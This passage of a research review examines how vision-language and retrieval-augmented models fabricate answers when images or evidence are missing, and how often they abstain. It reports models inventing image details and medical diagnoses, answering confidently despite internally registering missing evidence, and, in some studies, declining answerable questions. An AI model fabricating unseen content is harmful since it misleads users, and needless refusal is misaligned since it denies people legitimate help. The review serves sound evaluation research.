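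### Confidence without an image

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is more relevant to restraint than accuracy alone, because a well-calibrated model at least has a basis for declining to answer. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Vicuna-1.5-7B, the language model LLaVA was built from, on text-only exam questions. It measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so a perfect score is zero.

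Vicuna answered 53.9% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.20. LLaVA answered 39.8% correctly, with an error of 0.42. If LLaVA was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 82%, about twice its accuracy. Two other ways of measuring confidence gave smaller errors, but LLaVA's error was still larger than Vicuna's. In a second pair of models, the error was 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. This comparison is weaker because Qwen2.5-7B had no instruction tuning, so the difference may not come from visual training.

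Kim and colleagues also replaced the pictures in 4,500 visual questions with detailed descriptions that LLaVA had written without seeing the questions, so some descriptions must have left out the answer. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and its calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.25. A model with a general habit of consulting the evidence should have become less confident when the answer was missing, but LLaVA became badly overconfident.

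Missing details do not fully explain the drop in accuracy. When the researchers had an image generator draw a new picture from each description alone, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and the calibration error fell to 0.15. LLaVA apparently uses evidence better when it comes as an image than when much the same evidence comes in words, which suggests that at least part of what it learned is tied to image input.

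Kim and colleagues also tested LLaVA on VitaminC, in which a model judges whether claims are consistent with supplied evidence. LLaVA was right 51% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.45. They give no VitaminC score for Vicuna, so the result does not show whether visual training made LLaVA better or worse at this task. None of their experiments measures how often a model declines to answer.

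### Grounding inherited from the language model

Research on models' internal states gives some reason to expect transfer between pictures and text. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal state for a question with a picture and for the same question with a caption instead. After visual tuning, the two states were most alike in the middle layers, where the language model already represented the meaning of text. Training only the connector and layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B's language model gave 98.9% of the performance of full tuning. If pictures and passages share these layers, a habit learned from one could in principle apply to the other, but the study did not test for such a habit.

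The sharing may run mainly in the other direction, from text to pictures. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether an answer was true to the supplied context or hallucinated, and called the classifier's accuracy the head's "Truth Score".

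The scores of a language model's heads correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with those of the vision-language models built from it. When Choi and colleagues used different datasets for the two kinds of model, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64 between Vicuna and LLaVA models, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. They then strengthened the high-scoring heads, which reduced object hallucination in the vision-language models even when the scores came only from the language model.

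Visual training therefore seems to preserve a grounding ability the language model already had from text, more than it creates one. But a correlation shows only that the same heads rank highest before and after training. If visual training had raised every head's score by 5 points, the correlation would be the same, so these figures cannot rule out that it strengthens the ability.

### The missing experiment

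No published study appears to have directly tested whether image-anchored training makes a model more likely to answer only from the written evidence it is given. Such a test would need three copies of one language model: the original, one tuned on image-anchored examples, and one tuned on the same text without the images. The tuning data should contain no other text-only examples.

Each copy would then take a written version of the name-tag test, using two passages that are identical except that only one gives the larger dog's name, Max. A judge would grade meaning rather than word overlap, so longer replies would not lose points for length. If image-anchored training teaches a general habit, the copy trained with images should score higher than the other two.

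A fourth copy, trained to decline when images are blank or wrong, would test a weaker form of transfer. Song and colleagues' models learned to refuse on maths problems and then also refused on factual questions, so a model that learns to decline from pictures might also decline on passages, even if ordinary image-anchored examples don't teach this.

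## Tests of released models when the image is missing or surprising

Researchers outside the large AI companies cannot retrain a commercial model with and without its image data, so they can only change what they show the finished model, for instance by withholding the image or adding a leg to an animal in it. These tests cover much larger models than most training experiments do, and they are closer to what users experience.

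### Two hundred questions and no images

*Mirage* (Asadi et al., March 2026) introduced Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that do not exist. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, such as X-rays, licence plates, birds and floor plans. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as plain text with no attachment. The only instruction they added was "Answer based on the image", and only for questions that could be mistaken for general ones, such as what phase the moon is in.

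Many replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When asked to name an object in the sky, one model answered Mars, another Saturn and a third the Moon. These disagreements suggest that the models were making the images up rather than recalling a picture from training.

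Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones. The average of more than 60% was calculated from late-2025 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their developers have since replaced all of them, so the average may not hold for current models.

The rate also depended on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A similar instruction had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Ahmed and colleagues' pilot, but that model received a black or wrong image. Asadi and colleagues supplied no image, and their instruction may have led the models to answer as if there were one.

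The line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. The companies' own chat products detected a missing image more often than their developer interfaces did, but adding this line raised the chat products' mirage rates to similar levels. The line resembles the labels that software attaches to real uploads, so a failed upload could plausibly leave one behind.

Asadi and colleagues used the same line when they studied medical mirages. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. A serious type of heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common diagnoses. "Normal" and no diagnosis were also common, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them. The prompt asserted that there was an image and demanded a diagnosis, so the results show what the model invents under those conditions, not how often it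 would raise a false alarm in ordinary use.

### High benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks and calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without images, the four models tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. Some of this accuracy comes from lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has only yes/no questions, so a model that got 75% right with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 50/75, or 67%.

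The paper's counts of correct answers give more detail on three of the benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy without images, then with them.

| Model | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 → 76.0 | 43.9 → 65.5 | 43.8 → 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 → 68.0 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 44.9 → 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 → 81.0 | 37.9 → 77.8 | 32.1 → 68.8 |

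Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them, keeping only 47% to 55% of its accuracy when the images were removed. On medicine and microscopy, the images accounted for more than half of its accuracy. This conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images was the larger part for every model and benchmark. The counts come from a later step of the study, which may have used separate runs.

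These benchmark results are little evidence of whether models refrain from guessing, because the instructions for most of the multiple-choice sets told the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that guessed was following instructions. Phantom-0 is the better test because it did not prevent a model from replying that it saw no image.

The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model in "mirage mode" uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. The added instruction also asked for reasons, and they compared the two conditions on only one model, so the wording may have caused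 some of the drop.

The patterns in the questions can be strong enough for a model to answer without the image. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on questions from the same source. But the result matters for image-anchored training because ReXVQA's training questions come with real X-rays and checkable answers, and a model can still learn to answer most of them without the images. The image therefore adds little information about the answer, in the terms of Ahmed and colleagues' first proposition.

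Asadi and colleagues tried to isolate the questions that need the image by deleting every question that any of the three models in the table had answered correctly without it. About a quarter of each benchmark remained. This method overstates how many questions can be answered without the image, because models sometimes guess correctly by chance. On a benchmark with five options, three models guessing at random would eliminate 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

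GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% when only the remaining questions were counted, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Without images, it had answered all of these questions wrong, so repeating those answers would score zero. The below-chance score therefore suggests that GPT-5.1 often gave the same answer whether or not it had the image.

### Why GPT-5 looked restrained in OpenAI's test

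OpenAI had tried to train its models not to produce mirages months earlier. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that previous models would make up answers when a user asked about an image that was not available. OpenAI therefore created training tasks by removing important content from users' requests. It rewarded gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it replies, for admitting that it could not do the task. Other training tasks involved broken tools or coding problems with an obstacle the model could not overcome.

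One of the later tests removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The table compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. The first three rows give the percentage of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive, so lower is better. The last row gives the percentage of questions on which the model abstained, out of those where it should have.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
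|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without its charts | 87 | 9 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
| AbstentionBench (flawed or unanswerable questions) | 44 | 53 |

The improvement was largest on missing charts, which closely resemble one of the training tasks, and smallest on AbstentionBench, a benchmark from other researchers. One would expect this if the model had mainly learned to recognise the situations it was trained on, but the measures are too different for a strict comparison. The results also lack a control for false abstention.

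Yet GPT-5 also produced mirages on Phantom-0, reporting no acute abnormality on a nonexistent chest X-ray. The two results can both be right, partly because the 60% is an average over all the models. Asadi and colleagues show the individual rates only in a chart. OpenAI's 9% is also for a model that reasons before it replies, while the Phantom-0 results include GPT models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that no image is attached.

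The questions may matter too. A value on a particular chart is hard to guess from the question alone, but many Phantom-0 questions have a stock answer, such as the name of a popular houseplant.

The grading rules also differ. OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Asadi and colleagues count any reply as a mirage unless it mentions the missing image or expresses uncertainty. If a model asked about the moon replies "It is a waxing crescent," a grader looking for deception might let the reply pass because it doesn't claim to see a picture, but it would count as a mirage on Phantom-0. Running both sets of questions on one model, with the same settings and the same grader, would show how much each difference matters.

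### Missing attachments in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic ran a broader test on its model Claude Mythos Preview, using 500 prompts that each lacked something the model needed. Some mentioned an attachment that wasn't there, some contained a template with an unfilled slot, and others referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. The right response was to point out what was missing and ask for it. A second set of 500 prompts asked the model to run code, read files or query databases when it didn't have the tools to do so.

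In both sets, Mythos Preview invented content less often than any earlier Claude model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to the results, it avoided inventing content on 93.8% of the prompts with missing context, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model.

The progress did not last in the successor model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) published its results in June 2026, in a system card that also covers Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model invented nothing.

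| Model | Missing references | Unavailable tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 95 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 87 |

Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, but it made up missing material on 18% of prompts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. This helped it get more factual questions right, but also led it to fabricate when the necessary context was absent.

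Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview at rejecting false premises in questions about facts. A model can therefore get better at correcting a user's mistaken claim while getting worse at noticing that the user forgot the attachment. Ahmed and colleagues also found this separation in their experiments, where training a model on denials about real pictures did not stop it from answering questions about an all-black image.

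The scores cover all kinds of missing material, with no separate figure for images. Anthropic describes one case in which a placeholder had replaced the image. Mythos 5 described the picture in detail and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Anthropic then used a tool that translates the model's internal activations into short phrases, which repeatedly described the model as fabricating. This resembles He and Chen's finding that models can register missing evidence and still answer. However, this is only one example, and Anthropic warns that the tool can itself invent things.

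### Which part of training is responsible

None of these tests can identify which part of training made a model answer or decline. A commercial model learns from text, then from images with text, then from instructions and finally from rewards, and each stage could raise or lower its mirage rate. For example, one model might learn from image-anchored instructions to decline when the image is missing, then stop declining after later training that rewards correct answers, while another might never learn to decline. Both might produce mirages on 60% of Phantom-0, and a tester who saw only the finished models could not tell which was which.

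The fall on CharXiv from 87% for o3 to 9% for gpt-5-thinking is the closest of these results to causal evidence, because OpenAI trained for the behaviour before measuring it. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a version of gpt-5-thinking without that training. Anthropic's explanation for Mythos 5 describes a tendency in the model but does not trace it to particular training data.

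Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learn to ignore images during joint training on images and text, and they call for controlled training experiments to test this. Ahmed and colleagues ran such experiments, but no one knows whether ordinary answerable examples also raise the mirage rate of a commercial model, whose training is far more varied.

Asadi and colleagues suspect that the chat products have lower mirage rates because of safeguards the companies added, so some of the behaviour may not come from the model's training.

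### Images that contradict expectation

A model can also fall back on prior knowledge when it is given the right image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures edited to show birds with three legs and mammals with five. Asked how many legs each animal had, the models were right 2.12% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 94.14% gave the animal's usual number of legs, or about 92% of all answers.

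The extra leg is visible in these pictures, so declining to count would be a false abstention. The test measures whether a model's answer follows the picture when the picture conflicts with the model's priors. The equivalent for the beach photograph would be to give the larger dog a fifth leg and ask how many legs it has.

The models might give the wrong number because they recognise the animal and ignore its legs, or because they cannot make out the legs clearly. Both explanations predict the same wrong answers, since the usual number is the best guess when the legs are unclear. The models did slightly worse on birds than on mammals, and the researchers suggest that thin legs may be harder to detect, so poor visual perception probably plays some part.

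A newer test, *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026), paired ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. People were right about 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the errors again matched the usual count.

As with the brown dog, prior knowledge alone could produce the high score on ordinary pictures. A model that reads the number from the picture half the time and otherwise gives the usual number would be right about nearly every ordinary picture and half of the altered ones, which is close to what these models did.

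Gavrikov and colleagues therefore also examined the models' activations, which contained some of the visual evidence needed for the right answer. The models did not make full use of it. When the models gave the usual count, they attended less to the part of the picture showing the ears or legs. This supports the view that recognising a familiar animal makes the models stop inspecting the picture too early, although the evidence in the activations was only partial.

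The two studies used different pictures and models and counted different things, so the rise from 2% to nearly 50% does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

### Mistakes on easy pictures

Current models also misread simple pictures that contain nothing strange, so prior knowledge is not the only source of error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 text and image questions that most people find easy. Examples include counting the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

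The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

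These figures overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five strong models had already got wrong. The finding about reasoning time is more relevant to restraint. Reasoning can help a model notice that an attachment is missing, but it apparently helps much less when the model has misread a picture. The model may then state something false even if it bases its answer only on its reading of the image.

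*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar concentration of errors when it classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on a test of intuitive visual reasoning. Perception accounted for 53% of the failures and faulty logic for only 5%. Another 41% involved things that a picture implies without showing, such as a person's motive or the number of objects hidden behind an obstacle. The right answers to these questions go beyond what is visible, so a model that had learned to report only visible facts would lose points on them.

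## Comparison with answering from retrieved text

Companies keep most of the training behind commercial vision-language models private, but researchers have studied a similar problem in text for years and have published several of their training mixes. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the language model should base its answer on them. Like the photograph of the dogs, the passages come with the question, and anyone can check the answer against them.

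Suppose a dog-walking company's assistant answers questions from written reports of each walk. Its possible failures match the visual ones fairly closely.

| Failure | With passages | Visual counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported detail | The report has two dogs running on the beach, and the reply adds that they chased gulls | A hallucination about the right photograph |
| Irrelevant passage | The search finds a report about a different walk, and the reply still gives the larger dog's colour | A mirage on a wrong image |
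| No sufficient passage | The report describes the larger dog without naming it, and the reply calls it Max | A made-up name for a dog in the photograph |
| Passage that contradicts prior knowledge | The report gives the dog five legs, and the reply gives it four | Counting four legs in a picture that shows five |

Answering from an image and answering from retrieved text differ most when no evidence is given. A language model can properly name the capital of France from memory when it has no passages, but it cannot know the colour of a dog in a photograph it never received. An answer that goes beyond the retrieved passages is therefore a failure only if the model is supposed to rely on them alone.

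### SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 1.1 was a reading test in which every question had an answer in the accompanying paragraph, so a program could do well by picking the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether they answered it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer, creating SQuAD 2.0.

Crowdworkers wrote the new questions so that each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty protecting whales and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

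The best program scored 85.8 (F1, a measure of word overlap) on SQuAD 1.1, but a version trained on SQuAD 2.0 and able to decline questions scored only 66.3 on that test. People scored 91.2 and 89.5 on the two tests. A program trained only on answerable questions would always answer. About 51% of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are answerable, so even if the program still scored 85.8 on those, its total would be about 44, lower than the 48.9 it would get by declining every question.

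The difficulty of the unanswerable questions depended on how they were made. When Rajpurkar and colleagues paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, the best program scored 83.0, compared with 67.6 on the hand-written questions in the development set. Ahmed and colleagues' models likewise rejected wrong images more easily when the images came from another domain.

### Judging whether a passage is sufficient

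SQuAD 2.0 used paragraphs chosen by people, whereas a search program may return anything. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed sorting contexts by whether they are sufficient to answer the question. A context is sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

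The definition does not depend on knowing the true answer, so a passage that contains an error can still be sufficient. This also means a system can apply the definition while it is running, when the true answer is unknown.

The team labelled 115 difficult cases by hand. Many of the insufficient passages mentioned the person or thing in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the passage contained the correct answer matched them 81% of the time.

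The table shows how five models responded to the same cases, in percent. The context was sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52, so each case accounts for about two percentage points.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
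| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

All five models declined to answer much more often when the context was insufficient, but they still gave wrong answers in 15% to 40% of those cases.

Some answers were correct even though the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues give several reasons, including lucky guesses on yes/no questions and facts the model already knew. They count these answers as successes because their ideal system combines passages with its own knowledge, but they would be failures in a test of whether a model answers only from the evidence given.

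The researchers also report that models declined less often when given passages. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers call this paradoxical and suggest that any context makes a model more confident.

Much of the fall may be appropriate, however. The figure of 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, and 77.4% of its questions had sufficient context. A model that declined only the questions without sufficient context would decline 22.6%, so Gemini's 18.6% is only slightly too low. The overall rate does not show whether a model declines the right questions.

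*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It uses a text equivalent of the name-tag test, giving the model the same question with two contexts, one sufficient and one insufficient, which ideally differ only in the key information. The model should answer when the context is sufficient and decline when it isn't.

### Missing, conflicting and false passages

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) separated three problems that retrieval can cause. It tested 18 models on about 4,900 questions and told them to use only the context.

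To test the first problem, researchers used a language model to remove the answers from passages and told the tested models to reply "unknown" if the information was missing. The models' accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 points lower than on the original passages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 62% of the time. Phi-3-medium, a small open model, fell from 75.8% to 7.4%, partly because it didn't always use the required word. Its score was 25.3% when the researchers also accepted phrases such as "no information".

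For the second problem, the context contained two versions of a passage that supported different answers, and the correct reply was "conflict". Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 94% of these right and GPT-4o 93%, while the Phi-3 models averaged about 6%. When the researchers added the extra instruction to questions with ordinary passages, Claude's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

The third problem was passages that contradict common knowledge. In one example, a long passage claims that wood is magnetic and that this is why branches float. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no passage. When the passage supported a false answer, GPT-4o chose that answer only 47.5% of the time. People given a sample of the questions found it 95% of the time. Vision-language models make a similar mistake when they report an animal's usual number of legs for an image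 altered to show a different number.

Greater knowledge did not make models better at following the passage. GPT-4o ranked first of the 18 models without passages and seventeenth when given false ones, while Mistral-7B rose from last to third. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked near the top both times, so a model with extensive knowledge can still answer from the passage instead.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the context, because the models become overconfident in what they already know. A model could therefore score higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while becoming less likely to keep to the evidence it is given.

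Following a false passage isn't always desirable, though. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al.) raises this problem for medicine, where a model might receive altered trial evidence that conflicts with what it knows or with safety rules. A free-form reply could report the passage's claim and add that it seems wrong, but *FaithEval* could not credit such a reply because it used multiple-choice questions for its false passages.

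### Reasoning training and missing context

Ming and colleagues also found that models recognised missing and conflicting information more often when asked to explain their reasoning step by step. But the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have informed the answer. A reply also counted as correct if it mentioned the right word anywhere, and a longer reply has more chances to include it. The gain is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps models avoid answering beyond the evidence given.

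Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining to answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline. It counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as declining, whereas the stricter rule that Suresh and colleagues used for images does not.

Some of the questions lack information needed to answer them, like a question about a photograph that is missing. The researchers made these by taking maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. A problem about three dogs that each go on two walks a day might be reduced to "How many walks do they go on in a week?" Models often invented the missing details and solved the resulting problem, much as they describe pictures they never received.

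The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models declined 24% less often when they should have, and they were also worse at declining in maths and science, the subjects they were trained for. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not make it decline more often, and on one dataset it declined less. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning text but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not act on the distinction. He and Chen found the same for pictures.

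Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Instruction tuning and preference training made the model better at declining most kinds of question, but worse at declining questions with missing context, with a sharp drop during instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data had too few such questions. Ahmed and colleagues identified the same gap in image-anchored data. The final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, reduced declining again. OpenAI's training on requests with missing content may have counteracted this effect in gpt-5-thinking, which declined more often than o3 on this benchmark.

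### What the training mix has to contain

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) presents Trust-Align, a method for training models that answer from retrieved documents and cite them. Trust-Align uses DPO, which trains on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

The researchers started with about 10,000 questions from three datasets and found documents that supported the known answers. They combined relevant and irrelevant documents in different ways to make about 70,000 inputs. Some inputs contained only documents that resembled the right ones but lacked the answer, much like wrong images from the same domain.

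If the documents supported at least part of the known answer, GPT-4 wrote the accepted reply from the supported claims and added citations. Otherwise, the accepted reply was a refusal. The rejected replies were real mistakes by a version of LLaMA-2-7B, of five types: inaccurate answers, answers without support, refusals of answerable questions, unnecessary citations and citations that do not support the claim. The final set contained the 19,000 pairs with the most serious mistakes.

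Three scores measure the results. Correctness covers only claims that the documents support, so a model gains nothing by adding facts from memory. The citation score measures whether citations support the statements they are attached to. The refusal score averages two F1 values, one for identifying unanswerable questions and one for identifying answerable ones. On the ASQA dataset, where 64% of the questions are answerable, a model that always answers gets 0 for unanswerable questions and 78.3 for answerable ones, for a refusal score of 39.2.

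The table shows results on ASQA for versions of LLaMA-3-8B. FRONT is an earlier method for training models to cite sources.

| Version | Questions answered (%) | Correctness | Refusal | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, shown two worked examples | 1.5 | 3.0 | 28.6 | 86.5 |
| FRONT | 99.1 | 62.3 | 41.6 | 66.1 |
| Trust-Align, answerable questions only | 100.0 | 56.5 | 39.2 | 81.4 |
| Trust-Align, full mix | 56.4 | 53.9 | 65.5 | 88.3 |

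The third row is the closest text equivalent of training only on valid images. The model learned to support its statements with suitable citations, but it answered every question, even when the documents had no answer. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data raised the refusal score by 26 points and the citation score by 7. Similarly, LLaMA-2-7B answered 100% of questions when trained without unanswerable examples and 65% when trained with them. Citing evidence well and noticing that it is missing are therefore separate skills, as grounding and restraint were in the image experiments.

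The third row may overstate the effect of just leaving out unanswerable questions. One of the five error types is refusing an answerable question, so some of the remaining pairs would have had a refusal as the rejected answer. Those pairs would train the model against refusing, whereas standard image-anchored instructions contain no refusals.

Joren and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that avoids this problem. They trained Mistral-7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages and the datasets' own answers. Before training, the model declined to answer 11.8% of questions on the Musique dataset and 9.2% on HotpotQA. After this ordinary training on evidence and answers, it declined none.

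They then replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", either at random or only where the passages were insufficient. The models declined 0.8% to 2.2% of questions, still less than before training. The mix of training examples may explain this result, rather than a failure of training on declines to work for text. Only 44% of the HotpotQA questions they drew on had sufficient passages, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples lacked the evidence. At most 400 of these had "I don't know" as the target, so at least 720 taught the model to answer without support. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, by contrast, every blank or wrong image came with a decline.

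The choice of model version may also have hidden some of the effect. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the version with the most correct answers, and this rule favours versions that guess.

Trust-Align also helped on ExpertQA, a dataset not used in training. LLaMA-3-8B trained with Trust-Align had a refusal score of 67.1 there, compared with 42.5 for the original model and 24.9 for FRONT. But the trained model answered only 16% of the questions, and the score of a model that answered everything implies that about 31% were answerable. The trained model must therefore have wrongly declined nearly half of the answerable questions. Ahmed and colleagues' model was also overcautious in unfamiliar domains.

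In both fields, teaching models to hold back from answering depended heavily on examples in which the evidence was missing. But a text-only model may already decline most questions before such training. The original LLaMA-3-8B answered only 1.5% of the ASQA questions, so Trust-Align mainly made that model answer more often.

### Retrieved evidence for questions about pictures

A person might photograph a building and ask when it was completed. A model can identify the building from the picture, but it has to get the date from memory or from a retrieved passage. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,775 questions of this general kind. The evidence is sometimes text and sometimes another image, and some questions have no picture of their own.

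The researchers gave each model the right evidence alone, the right evidence mixed with distractors, or distractors alone. Distractors are related passages or images that do not contain the answer. The instructions recommended declining to answer if unsure. The table shows results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Right evidence: correct | Right evidence: declined | Mixed: correct | Mixed: declined | Distractors: declined | Distractors: wrong |
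|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0 | 5.1 | 45.2 | 5.3 | 13.7 | 83.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 23.5 | 61.6 | 83.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 32.1 | 59.4 | 88.3 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 26.3 | 51.0 | 28.5 | 76.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 | 73.1 | 14.3 | 59.5 | 15.0 | 61.2 | 34.7 |

Claude Opus 4 looks the most restrained when given only distractors, but it also declined to answer 42% of questions when given exactly the evidence it needed. GPT-5 declined less often in both cases. Removing the right evidence raised the decline rate by about 47 points for both models, so they may differ more in how readily they decline than in how well they recognise missing evidence. The rise was only 9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

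The way the questions were selected may make Qwen look worse than it is. To remove questions that models could answer without retrieval, Moratelli and colleagues kept only those that four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had all answered wrongly. This filter also removed any question that one of the four had declined to answer. It partly explains why Qwen gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions without retrieved evidence, and it may also have raised Qwen's error rate with distractors.

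Stronger instructions to decline reduced wrong answers but also correct ones, as they did for questions about pictures alone. Without an instruction to decline, Mistral-Small-3.1 declined 16.9% of questions with mixed evidence and 57.6% of those with only distractors. With the strictest instruction, it declined 89.9% and 98.2%. It gave almost no wrong answers, but its accuracy with mixed evidence fell from 57.7% to 9.2%.

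The researchers also varied whether the right evidence and the distractors were text or images. Claude Opus 4 answered 84.3% of questions correctly when the evidence was text and the distractors were images. When the evidence was an image, its accuracy was 35.3% with image distractors and 28.9% with text distractors. The researchers conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence.

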